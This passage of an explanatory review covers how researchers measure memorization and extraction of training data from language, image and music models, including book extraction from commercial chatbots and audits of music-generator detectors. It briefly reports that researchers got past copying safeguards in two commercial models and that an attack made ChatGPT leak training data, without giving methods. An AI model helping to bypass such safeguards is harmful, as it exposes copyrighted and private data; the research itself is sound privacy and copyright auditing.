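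Greedy decoding can also miss a passage that users would receive often. Suppose that 49 of a passage's 50 tokens each have a probability of 0.99, and the remaining one has 0.4 while a wrong token has 0.5. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token every time, but sampling reproduces the passage about one time in four, since 0.4 × 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.24. Hayes and colleagues found a real example in Pythia 12B, an open research model. Greedy decoding got the first 36 tokens of a suffix right, then chose the most likely token when the correct one ranked second, and it did not return to the correct text. Sampling reproduced the full suffix 16.2% of the time.

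A tester who can see the model's probabilities can run the known text through the model once and multiply the 50 resulting probabilities, instead of sampling. To check this shortcut, Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results agreed with the formula. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that do not write strictly from left to right, by multiplying the probability of each token at the step where the model fills it in. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model stays the same. A commercial service may break both assumptions by changing its model or filtering its outputs.

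The choice between greedy decoding and sampling greatly affects the reported rate. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is in Pythia's training data. They sampled only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, which made many suffixes impossible to generate.

| Model | Emails extracted by greedy decoding | Emails extractable with unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|
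| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

With few samples, the sampling rate falls below the greedy rate. When each email had to have a 99.9% chance of being extracted, Pythia 2.8B needed about 169 samples per email to match its greedy rate. The choice of measure can also change how models compare. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher sampling rate at every number of attempts. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model leaks less than a rival's by one measure, even though it leaks more by the other.

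To check whether luck explained the extractions, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails that Pythia 2.8B had never seen. For 4.4% of the training emails and 0.3% of the unseen ones, the model had at least a 90% chance of reproducing the email within 500,000 attempts.

### Copies, model size and cues

Early extraction studies generated many outputs and picked out the suspicious ones. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated text with OpenAI's GPT-2, selected the samples most likely to be memorized, and reviewed them by hand. This review verified about 600 memorized sequences, according to Nasr and colleagues. Nasr's team later extracted 30 million from GPT-Neo 6B, but they generated far more text and could search the whole training set automatically.

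Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that the extraction rate rises with model size, the number of copies of a text in the training data, and prompt length. All three relationships are log-linear, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds roughly as much to the extraction rate as going from one copy to 10. *Shared Path* (2025) found largely the same effects of model size and prompt length in multilingual models, although the largest model in the MT5 family memorized less than expected.

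Each extra copy of a text gives training another chance to raise the probabilities of the same tokens. Among phone numbers that occur repeatedly in Pythia's training data, Hayes and colleagues were more likely to extract those that occurred more often. The survey *Language Model Behavior* reports that deduplication, the removal of repeated copies, can cut memorization by up to a factor of ten. But deleting duplicate files may leave many copies of a famous verse behind, because other pages quote it. A song that thousands of websites reprint is therefore at much greater risk of being memorized than an obscure one.

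Image generators also memorize training examples. Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. For *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and another team generated images with both models and used an automatic score to flag those most likely to come from the training data. They recovered more than a hundred near-identical copies of training images, including company logos and photographs of identifiable people. When they gave Stable Diffusion only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", it returned a close copy of a training photograph of her. The count of a hundred or so images includes only the copies this search found, so it doesn't estimate how many the models had memorized.

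The same team trained hundreds of small diffusion models to study the causes, and found that diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. The prompt seems to matter a great deal. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) summarises earlier work in which the wording of the training captions strongly affected which images the model returned. The title of a May 2026 paper, *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, suggests that the cause lies in the numerical form in which the model receives the prompt's words.

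### Whole books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books individually on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They drew half at random and chose the rest, which included popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

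For each book, the researchers slid a 100-token window through the text, ten characters at a time. In each window, they calculated the probability q that the model would continue the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if q was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside extracted passages.

Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Coverage of the Harry Potter book was about 96%. The next table uses stricter cut-offs and adds *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

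| Model | *Harry Potter*, q at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, q at least 10% | *Harry Potter*, q at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, q at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

All three models had trained on Books3. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from that collection, so a developer could have truthfully quoted this low average even though the model had memorized nearly all of *1984*. Memorization also varied widely between developers' models. Memorized passages covered about 49% of *The Alchemist* in Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 4% in DeepSeek V1 67B and about 6% in Qwen 2.5 72B, which are similar in size.

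Coverage depends on the length of the prefix. Extraction from Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Large parts of other books could not be extracted at any prefix length tested, which suggests that the long prefixes revealed memorized text rather than just making any text easy to guess.

Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after training had ended, so memorization should have been impossible. They found no passage above the 0.1% cut-off except copyright notices and popular quotations. Apart from those exceptions, the most predictable passage in one of the novels, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight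 Years in Power*. The model reproduced only widely quoted passages, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. A match with a few lines of a book is therefore weak evidence that the developer trained on the book itself.

The tester supplies a fresh piece of the original for every window, so high coverage does not show that someone without the text could extract the whole book. The researchers therefore tried to regenerate *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B. The only original text they gave it was "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first sentence. They used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step, and fed the model's output back to it. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, they inserted the next chapter number. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of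 1. They describe it as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

Many other passages show evidence of memorization in the model's probabilities, but no realistic number of samples would reproduce them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues calculated the probability of Llama 3.1 70B generating each passage of *The Da Vinci Code*. They compared the results with those for a recent book by the same author that the model could not have seen, after removing quotations from older texts. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* were more probable than anything in the newer book, and the researchers counted these as memorized. But passages covering only 12.3% had a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least probable memorized passages would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to reach a 95% chance, which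 would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

The two percentages apply to different versions of the non-memorization claim. The 68.5% is evidence against a developer's claim that the weights don't encode any particular training work, but only the 12.3% is relevant to what a determined user could obtain by sampling.

### Books from four commercial models

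Commercial services usually hide token probabilities and add safeguards against copying, so testers have to judge the models by their outputs. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They chose 13 books, most of which Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorized. Eleven were still in copyright in the United States.

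The researchers gave each of four models a short passage from the opening of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the continuation roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more until the model refused, it reached the end, or they hit a fixed limit on requests. All the text after the opening passage came from the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request, but the researchers had to get past safeguards in the other two. They told all four companies about the results and waited 90 days before publishing.

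Their main score is the share of a book's words that came out in order, in near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are the results of their best single run for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
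| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers also extracted more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and at least 32% of three other books. Most of the other experiments extracted 10% of the book or less. The opening request failed with all four models for *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, and *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel from July 2025. The researchers included the second novel as a control because it was published after all four models' training data ended.

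A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% of *Harry Potter* extracted from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced is about 3,700 words. The same procedure extracted no passage of *A Game of Thrones* long enough to count from GPT-4.1, although the model wrote scenes with the book's characters and plot. Ahmed and colleagues left such scenes out of the score, which measures only copied wording.

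The researchers tuned the settings separately for each model and report the runs that extracted the most, so the table does not rank the models by how much they had memorized. The researchers also warn against using it to compare the models' overall risk. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter, so its score can't be used to determine what its weights contain. The results apply only to 2025 versions of these products, and Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application by the end of November that year.

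Even so, the experiment refutes any claim that these services could not reproduce books from their training data. When Ahmed and colleagues published, two American judges had ruled on the training of language models, and both had noted that the authors who sued lacked compelling evidence of copied output. Most runs cost little, so the lack of such evidence in court may mean only that nobody had run a suitable test.

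Other closed models have leaked shorter passages. In the published version of their free-generation study, Nasr and colleagues (2025) report that an attack made ChatGPT emit training data at 150 times its normal rate. They concluded that training a model to behave as a chatbot does not remove what it has memorized.

### Passages that are almost memorized

An exact-match test does not count a 50-token passage as reproduced if one comma is wrong. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests miss. They used 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and allowed up to five tokens to be inserted, deleted or replaced.

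| Method | Exact copies only | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% of passages | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% per sample | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most permissive combination found about four times as many passages as the standard test. Chance matches don't explain the increase, because the rates stayed close to zero for Wikipedia text that appeared after the model's training. The figures in the second row are minimums because nobody can add up the probabilities of every near-copy of a passage. The researchers instead searched for the most probable near-copies, which took about as much computation as generating 20 ordinary samples per passage.

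The gap was widest for large models. In *The Great Gatsby*, allowing small edits added 76 extractable passages for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. For about 80% of those 1,606, the sampling method could not have produced the exact text. Many of the edits were trivial, such as a space after a dash. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the novel.

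Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, measured near misses token by token. They took 7,000 training passages from seven sources, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code. For each of the last ten tokens in a passage, they gave Pythia 6.9B the true text before it and checked whether the model ranked that token as most likely. The number of misses, k, measures how far greedy decoding is from reproducing the ending.

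The model predicted all ten tokens correctly in 10.5% of passages and missed one or two in 18.7%. Code had the highest rate of perfect predictions, at more than 40% of the passages from the software site GitHub. Chen and Shokri call the remaining 89.5% of all passages "partially memorized", which seems too broad. The model missed at least four of the ten tokens in more than half of the 7,000 passages, and a good language model can guess several tokens of an ordinary sentence it has never read. The passages with one or two misses are better candidates, although lucky completions were also common at ten tokens in the Wikipedia comparison.

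To recover the near misses, Chen and Shokri compared the model with a much smaller one from the same family, which memorizes less. If the large model gives a token probability f and the small model gives it h, the token's score at their chosen setting is

score = 2f / (1.5h + 0.5).

Suppose a common word has a probability of 0.5 in both models, while the true next word has a probability of 0.4 in the large model and 0.05 in the small one. Greedy decoding picks the common word. The new method scores the common word 0.8 and the true word about 1.39, so it picks the true word, which is eight times as probable in the large model as in the small one.

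This method rarely repaired a whole passage. Averaged over the seven sources, it recovered 9.1% of the endings with one miss and 0.2% of those with two. It also reproduced only 87.1% of the endings that greedy decoding had got right. Since those endings outnumber the ones with one miss, the method alone would probably extract slightly less text than greedy decoding. An auditor would gain from it only by running it on the passages that the greedy test had failed to extract.

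## What counts as a match in text, images and music

Two auditors can examine the same outputs and report very different numbers of copies because they use different match rules. A match rule consists of a detector, which scores how closely an output resembles a training example, and a threshold, the score above which the auditor calls the pair a match.

### Text: identical words and small changes

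The standard test requires 50 tokens, or about 38 English words, to be identical. Looser rules allow the passages to differ by a limited edit distance. Hamming distance counts the positions where two passages differ. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one passage into the other.

Suppose a training text reads "The old ferry left the harbour at dawn with nine empty barrels". For simplicity, the tester counts words instead of tokens and compares only the first twelve.

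| Model output | Exact match | Hamming distance | Levenshtein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old ferry left the harbour at dusk with nine empty barrels | No | 1 | 1 |
| The old grey ferry left the harbour at dawn with nine empty | No | 10 | 2 |

If the tester allows two differences, the "dusk" version counts as a match under both distances. The "grey" version counts only under Levenshtein distance, because the extra word pushes every later word out of position. Neither distance would detect a paraphrase such as "At dawn the old ferry sailed, carrying nine barrels with nothing inside". Both also give every change the same weight, whether it alters a comma or reverses the meaning of the sentence.

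Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 1 13B with one passage from *The Great Gatsby* and found a 14.3% chance that it would continue with the book's exact words. Counting just two near-copies as well raised the probability of a match to at least 35.8%.

For whole books, Ahmed and colleagues used near-verbatim recall. Their program finds the longest run of words that the output shares with the book, then repeats the search on either side of it. It joins neighbouring runs if no more than two unmatched words separate them and the gaps in the two texts are about equally long, and it discards blocks with fewer than 20 matched words. A second pass joins blocks up to ten words apart and discards those with fewer than 100 matched words. The score is

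near-verbatim recall = matched words in the remaining blocks / words in the book.

Near-verbatim recall and the 50-token test can disagree in either direction. If a model reproduces 500 words of a novel but changes every 25th word, no run is longer than 24 words, so the 50-token test finds nothing. Near-verbatim recall joins the runs and counts 480 matched words. If the model reproduces a 60-word poem perfectly, the 50-token test finds it, but near-verbatim recall is zero.

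Ahmed and colleagues chose the 100-word minimum because they didn't know exactly what the commercial models had trained on and wanted memorization to be by far the most plausible explanation for any match. The minimum suits novels, but an auditor who applied it to song lyrics would miss every copied chorus shorter than 100 words. The score also leaves out some passages that the model reproduces in the wrong order.

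### Images: pixels and embeddings

The simplest way to compare two images of the same size is to subtract one from the other, pixel by pixel. With N pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a common distance is

d(x, y) = √[(1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²].

Counting any pair of images with a distance below 0.15 as a match works for near-identical files but can fail badly on other pairs. If a model reproduces a fine black-and-white chequerboard shifted sideways by one square, every pixel changes and the distance is 1, the maximum, although a viewer would see the same pattern. Two white images with unrelated black logos in different corners, each logo covering 1% of its image, differ in only 2% of their pixels, so the distance is √0.02 ≈ 0.14 and the pair counts as a match.

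The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows and averages the results (Ji, Wang and colleagues, *SSIMuse*, 2025). It is less sensitive to an overall change in brightness, but the windows must still line up, and blank areas still raise the average.

Copy-detection embeddings deal better with altered copies. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to summarise an item. Engineers train the network to give similar lists to a picture and to cropped, recoloured or compressed versions of it. The detector then compares two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

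cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The auditor flags every pair that scores above a fixed cutoff, such as 0.5. How strict that cutoff is depends on the network and the pictures. Two passport photographs of different people may score higher than a photograph and a heavily cropped copy of it, so the auditor has to check the cutoff on pairs known not to be copies.

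### Music: the recording and the composition

A music generator can copy a recording, reproducing both its notes and its sound. It can also copy only the composition, playing the same melody or chords in a different timbre (the quality that distinguishes a piano from a guitar playing the same note). Most detectors are suited to one of these kinds of copying.

Audio-token tests are the closest equivalent to the 50-token rule for music. Software converts the generated audio and the training recording into series of tokens, and the tester counts how many match. The tokens describe the sound of a particular performance, so the same tune played on another instrument produces different tokens.

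General audio embeddings, such as CLAP and MERT, summarise how a clip sounds overall. Version-identification models learn from different performances of the same songs, so they can recognise a cover despite new instruments or a new singer.

Some music models write notes instead of sound, so their developers can compare the notation directly. *ChatMusician* (2024) reports that 0.02% of one such model's outputs were identical to the training tune and that twelve times as many, 0.24%, shared at least 80% of its tokens. However, the paper also reports that the test used 500 training examples. One example in 500 is 0.2%, so the percentages can't be simple shares of that sample.

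### Audits that developers have published

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists six music generators whose developers published memorization audits. The audits appear in *Jukebox* (2020), *MusicLM* (2023), *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (MusicGen, 2023), *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (Stable Audio 2, 2024), *Stable Audio Open* (2024) and *YuE* (2025). The five audits before YuE's are now mostly of historical interest.

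| System | What the developers compared | Detector | Threshold | Did anyone listen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jukebox | Outputs with the songs whose lyrics or opening they had used as prompts | Developers' ears | None | Yes |
| MusicLM | 5-second continuations of training clips with the real continuations | Audio tokens | All tokens identical, or a matching cost set at 0.85 | No listening test |
| MusicGen | 5-second continuations of 20,000 training clips with the real continuations | Audio tokens | 100% or at least 80% identical | No |
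| Stable Audio 2 | Outputs from 6,152 prompts with the whole training set | CLAP | None; the 50 closest outputs | Yes |
| Stable Audio Open | Outputs, including those from 11,000 random training prompts, with the whole training set | CLAP | None; the 50 closest outputs | Yes |
| YuE | Outputs based on training songs with 1,200 training samples | ByteCover2, a version-identification model | None; the spread of the highest scores | No |

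Kim and colleagues list a "manual threshold" for both Stable Audio models. The developers used that threshold only to find repeated recordings within the training data. They used rank to choose which outputs to listen to.

The Jukebox, MusicLM and MusicGen audits compared each output only with the song that had prompted it, so they would have missed a copy of any other training song. Jukebox's developers noticed no similarity when they gave the model only an artist and lyrics from the training data. But when they gave it 12 seconds of a song with singing, the continuation was more likely to imitate the original tune and rhythm. Any resemblance disappeared after about 30 seconds.

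MusicLM's developers found exact token matches in fewer than 0.2% of examples and approximate matches in about 1%. For the approximate test, they counted how often each token occurred in the two clips and calculated how much they would have to change one set of counts to get the other. They set the threshold so that fewer than 0.01% of mismatched clips would pass. But this method ignores the order of the tokens, so two clips with the same sounds in a different order would get a perfect score.

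The closest approximate matches also had very little variety. Their tokens had an average entropy of 1.0 bit, equivalent to two equally common tokens, while a typical clip had 4.6 bits, equivalent to about 24. Many of these matches may therefore have been sustained sounds or simple loops, which are weak evidence of copying a song.

The Stable Audio teams listened to outputs and reported no memorization. The most similar outputs from Stable Audio Open were well-defined sounds, such as "storm" or "1000Hz". Both teams used prompts from recordings that appeared more than once in the training data, because copies of these were most likely. But they mainly listened to the outputs that CLAP ranked as closest, so they would have missed any copy that CLAP ranked too low.

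YuE's developers gave the model the original lyrics and 30 seconds of audio from training songs, which should encourage copying. The highest 1% of ByteCover2 similarity scores were still well below those of known cover versions. The developers concluded that YuE does not copy extensively, although short drum loops sometimes recur.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the published scores. The description suggests that they compared every output with every training sample. With 1,200 of each, there are 1.44 million pairs, and the top 1% contains 14,400. Only 1,200 of the 1.44 million pairs contain an output and the song that prompted it. Even if every output had copied its song, those pairs would make up only a twelfth of the top 1% and might barely move its median. ByteCover2 also compares entire songs, so one copied chorus might not raise the score much.

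But *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) describes later work by Roh and colleagues, who got YuE to replicate songs by prompting it with the songs' exact lyrics. In October 2026, *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, by Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, still cited the YuE paper as an example of measuring memorization.

### Six detectors tested on the same outputs

None of the six audits had a set of confirmed copies to test its detector on. Kim and colleagues built one from the outputs of MixAudio, a generator made by the Seoul company Neutune, where most of them work. MixAudio produces stems, the separate instrument tracks of a song. Users supply a short recording as a prompt for each stem and can add a mix of existing stems as context.

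The researchers generated 994 stems for melodic instruments, such as guitars and keyboards, leaving out bass, drums and vocals. Half of the stems used prompts and context from tracks held out of training. The other half repeated the exact conditions under which the model had seen a training track, because these seemed most likely to bring out memorized music.

Four detectors searched the training set for the closest match to each stem. Two were version-identification models, Neutune's own musicDNA and the public model CLEWS, and the other two were CLAP and MERT. The researchers set each detector's threshold at its 25th-highest score on the 497 stems from held-out tracks. This rule flags 5% of those stems even if the model has copied nothing.

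Between them, the detectors flagged 171 stems. Three listeners, all authors on the paper, compared each one with the training stem it had matched and with the recording behind the prompt. They didn't know which detector had flagged it. All three chose the same category for 84% of the matches, and for 90% they agreed on whether the match was a memorization. A majority vote settled most of the rest.

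The listeners confirmed 32 memorizations, but only one was a training recording that the model had not received as input. When the researchers regenerated that stem with eight different random seeds, the model reproduced the recording every time. It never did so without the context.

The other 31 were duplicate registrations, in which the recording behind the prompt also appeared in the training set under a second entry. The output sounded like both entries, so the model may have reproduced the recording from memory or followed its prompt. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that listeners cannot tell which happened, but count all 31 as memorizations. The 31 are useful for testing whether a detector recognises a close match, but are weak evidence of how much MixAudio has memorized.

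At least nine of the 31 came from held-out tracks, so the training set must have contained duplicates of some recordings that were supposedly absent from training.

The researchers then scored the four detectors on the 171 stems, along with two token tests modelled on the MusicGen and MusicLM audits.

| Detector | Stems flagged | Confirmed memorizations found | Recall within the pool | Precision |
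|---|---|---|---|---|
| musicDNA | 59 | 29 | 91% | 49% |
| CLEWS | 60 | 22 | 69% | 37% |
| MERT | 49 | At least 7 | At least 22% | At least 14% |
| CLAP | 56 | 1 | 3% | 2% |
| MusicLM-style token test | 34 | 1 | 3% | 3% |
| MusicGen-style token test | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Of the 56 stems that scored above CLAP's threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.971, 55 were unrelated to their matches. This is surprising, because nearly all the confirmed copies sounded like the original recording and not only like the same composition. The reason seems to be that CLAP also gave very high scores to unrelated stems with a similar timbre. This weakens the Stable Audio findings, although CLAP may do better on full recordings than on single instruments. Both Stable Audio teams had used it successfully to find exact duplicates in their training data.

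The MusicGen-style test required at least 80% of the tokens to agree position by position. A small difference in timing can put many tokens out of place, as the extra word did in the ferry sentence. Two recordings that sound the same can also produce different tokens. If this is also true of the other generators' tokens, there could be many audible copies despite the low match rates in the early audits.

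The recall figures are probably too high. Recall should be the share of all memorized stems that a detector finds, but the listeners never heard the 823 stems that no detector had flagged. If u of those stems were also memorized, musicDNA's true recall would be

29 / (32 + u).

If 32 of the unheard stems, or about 4%, were undiscovered copies, recall would fall from 91% to 45%. The comparison also favours the four detectors used to select the pool, because the pool includes every copy that musicDNA found but excludes any that only a token test would have flagged. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures leave out unflagged copies. They could have estimated the number of these copies by also listening to a random sample of the 823 unheard stems.

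MusicDNA's lead over CLEWS comes from seven cases, in a test that used the catalogue of the company that built MusicDNA and labels from that company's researchers. The much larger gap between the version-identification models and CLAP is less likely to depend on the choice of catalogue and labellers.

The listeners found no instance of MixAudio copying a composition in a new timbre, so the test does not show which detector would find such a copy, even though musicDNA and CLEWS were designed to do so. Kim and colleagues expect models that generate vocals from lyrics to produce such copies.

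### Copies of the tune alone

In *MelodySim*, Lu, Geist and colleagues (2025) made their own copies of compositions to test a detector. They produced three variations of each of 1,568 instrumental pieces, keeping the melody almost unchanged but replacing instruments, removing parts, breaking up chords, and altering the key and tempo. They then trained the detector to recognise versions of the same piece.

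MelodySim compares songs in 10-second windows and counts two windows as a match if their similarity score is above 0.5. It reports plagiarism if more than 20% of the windows in both songs have a match. In a pair of four-minute songs, at least five windows in each must match, so one copied 15-second hook would not be enough.

The detector classified 97% of the test pairs correctly, but the test was fairly easy. Of the 546 pairs from the same piece, 78 compared a file with itself. The detector also flagged about 6% of pairs from different pieces. At that rate, comparing one output with 10,000 songs would produce roughly 600 false matches. Lu and colleagues suspect that the detector responds partly to the music's texture instead of its melody. Listeners rated the melodies of altered pairs only 4.5 out of 7 for similarity on average, so some of the variations may have changed the tune more than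 intended.

SSIMuse, the detector that Ji and colleagues built, works on notes instead of sound. It lays each piece out as a grid, with pitch on one axis and time on the other, and calculates

overlap = cells filled in both pieces / cells filled in either piece.

The two invented eight-note phrases used earlier to illustrate the musicologist's method have six matching notes, and each has two of its own, so the overlap is 6/10, or 0.6. Their percent melodic identity was 75%, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag them under that measure but not under overlap. SSIMuse ignores octaves and tries all 12 transpositions and 17 changes of speed, so it can find a tune that a model has moved to another key or played at half speed.

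Ji and colleagues tested SSIMuse and three other detectors on 29 real plagiarism cases. For each case, the detector had to pick the original melody from the 29 candidates. SSIMuse picked correctly in 23 cases, an older melody detector called BMM-Det in 24, MERT in 16, and CLAP in 12. The researchers played every melody with the same piano sound, so differences in timbre cannot explain CLAP's poor result.

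A second test used 18 cases where courts had found infringement and 39 candidates. SSIMuse and MERT each found nine originals, BMM-Det eight and CLAP five. Both tests always included the original among the candidates, so neither shows how often the detectors would flag a song that copied nothing. If a model produces sound, an auditor would also have to transcribe its outputs, and transcription errors would lower the scores.

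A detector can also look for one training song that is much closer to the output than all the others. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) describes a measure that compares an output's distance from the nearest training melody with its distance from the second nearest. This avoids flagging a tune that resembles hundreds of songs equally. But if the training set contains the copied song twice, both distances will be small and the copy will not stand out, even though repeated songs are the ones a model is most likely to memorize.

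### Detectors compared with an expert's ear

Suppose a model generates the melody of "He's So Fine" on a cello, two semitones lower and 10% slower. A musicologist would recognise it at once and, after transposing it, would find the same notes in the same order. A token test would almost certainly find no match, because the sound has changed throughout. It would probably also miss a famous chorus sung by a new singer, because the tokens also encode the voice.

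Token tests can find copies that the musicologist's comparison of notes would discount. If a generator reproduces five seconds of a recorded drum loop, the tokens may match exactly, but the expert would probably discard the match as common material if thousands of songs share the rhythm. The output may still be a copy of a protected recording. The drum loops that YuE's developers noticed could be copies of this kind. To find out, someone would have to compare the sounds, because a transcription looks the same whether the model copied the recording or generated a new performance of the pattern.

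Version-identification models come closer to what the expert listens for, but they don't filter out common material. The listeners in Kim and colleagues' study decided that ten of the 60 stems CLEWS had flagged shared only commonplace elements with their matches, such as a stock chord progression. MusicDNA flagged one such stem. The listeners asked themselves whether reusing the shared material in their own music would raise a plagiarism concern. That is similar to a musicologist's judgment, but they did not search earlier music to check how common the material was.

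Nobody can listen to a million training songs for every output, so an expert hears only the pairs that a detector flags. The expert can correct this kind of false match, but can't correct a missed match because they never hear it.

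## Telling copying from coincidence and common material

When an output closely matches a training work, the model may have copied it, the match may be a coincidence, or both may contain material that thousands of other works share. People also produce close matches by coincidence. In *Is incidental re-creation likely to happen in pop music?*, Frieler and Riedemann (2009) asked participants to invent short, catchy melodies over a backing track with a very common chord sequence. They compared the melodies with each other and with five hit songs over the same chords, and found at least two very similar pairs in each comparison. A participant whose melody matched a hit may have half-remembered the song, so the matches between participants are better evidence of coincidence, although two participants could also have half-remembered the same third song.

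### How the two fields rule out other explanations

Each legal concept that musicologists work with has a rough statistical equivalent. A null distribution is the spread of similarity scores we would expect if the model had copied nothing. A p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a score at least as high as the one observed.

| Question | Forensic musicology | Machine-learning audit | Where the parallel breaks |
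|---|---|---|---|
| Was copying possible? | Access: the songwriter could have heard the earlier song | The work is in the training data | Developers often admit this; courts usually have to infer a person's access |
| Is the shared material common? | Prior art: earlier songs with the same passage | Controls: works the model did not memorize, tested in the same way | Prior art shows where else a passage occurs; controls show how high scores get without copying |
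| Could the match have arisen without copying? | Independent creation: evidence of how the song was written | Null distribution | One is the history of a single song, the other a statistic about many works |
| Is the match too close for any other explanation? | Striking similarity, in an expert's opinion | A small p-value | A p-value rules out only the explanations that the null distribution covers |

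The most important difference is in access. In Selle v Gibb, the case over the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love", Ronald Selle had played his song two or three times around Chicago and sent it to eleven music companies, eight of which returned it. The appeals court, whose opinion Cronin reproduces with a commentary, held that this left only a bare possibility of access. OpenAI, by contrast, agreed that all nine songs in the GEMA case were in its training data. Such an admission establishes that copying was possible, but it is weak evidence that copying happened, since a model may memorize very little of its training data.

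Courts already use earlier works to judge whether a similarity is coincidental. According to an opinion in Filmsuits' *The Secret of Santa Vittoria lawsuit* (2020), similar phrases in earlier works show that the musical language was so ordinary that coincidence was likely. Frieler and Müllensiefen (2020), in *Neue Entwicklungen in der forensischen Musikpsychologie*, propose measuring how ordinary a melody is by comparing it with a large collection of melodies. The more often its short fragments occur in the collection, the less information they carry and the less individual the melody is. They report that pop melodies consist entirely of short fragments that occur in many other songs, especially when rhythm is ignored. If so, only longer passages can indicate a particular source.

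Evidence of independent creation can defeat a copyright claim outright. The Bee Gees played the court a working tape from a studio near Paris that captured the tune taking shape. In another case, the Eleventh Circuit (1986), a federal appeals court, held that uncontradicted testimony of independent creation fully negated the claim. A null distribution can only show that equally close matches are common without copying, so it can't rule out that the model copied a particular output.

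The testimony of Selle's expert illustrates why a similarity score needs a null distribution. In the first eight bars, 24 of the 34 notes in Selle's melody matched the Bee Gees' in pitch and position. But the defence prepared a tape comparing both songs with excerpts from the Beatles, Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and earlier songs by Barry Gibb, and the court heard at least superficial similarities among them all. Selle's expert did not address these comparisons.

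*Selle v. Gibb and the Forensic Analysis of Plagiarism* notes that proving striking similarity requires expert testimony, so a listener's impression is not enough. At the trial, Maurice Gibb mistook part of Selle's tune for his own song. Cronin comments that this confirms the melodies were alike but is no evidence of access. The court thought that a repeated mistake would be better evidence of a connection. The same is true of models, since a model is unlikely to reproduce by chance a misprint found in only one edition of a novel.

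### Null distributions and false discoveries

Suppose a song scores 0.8 on a detector. To find out whether 0.8 is unusual, an auditor can run the same test on control songs that the model cannot have memorized, and calculate

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (1 + number of controls).

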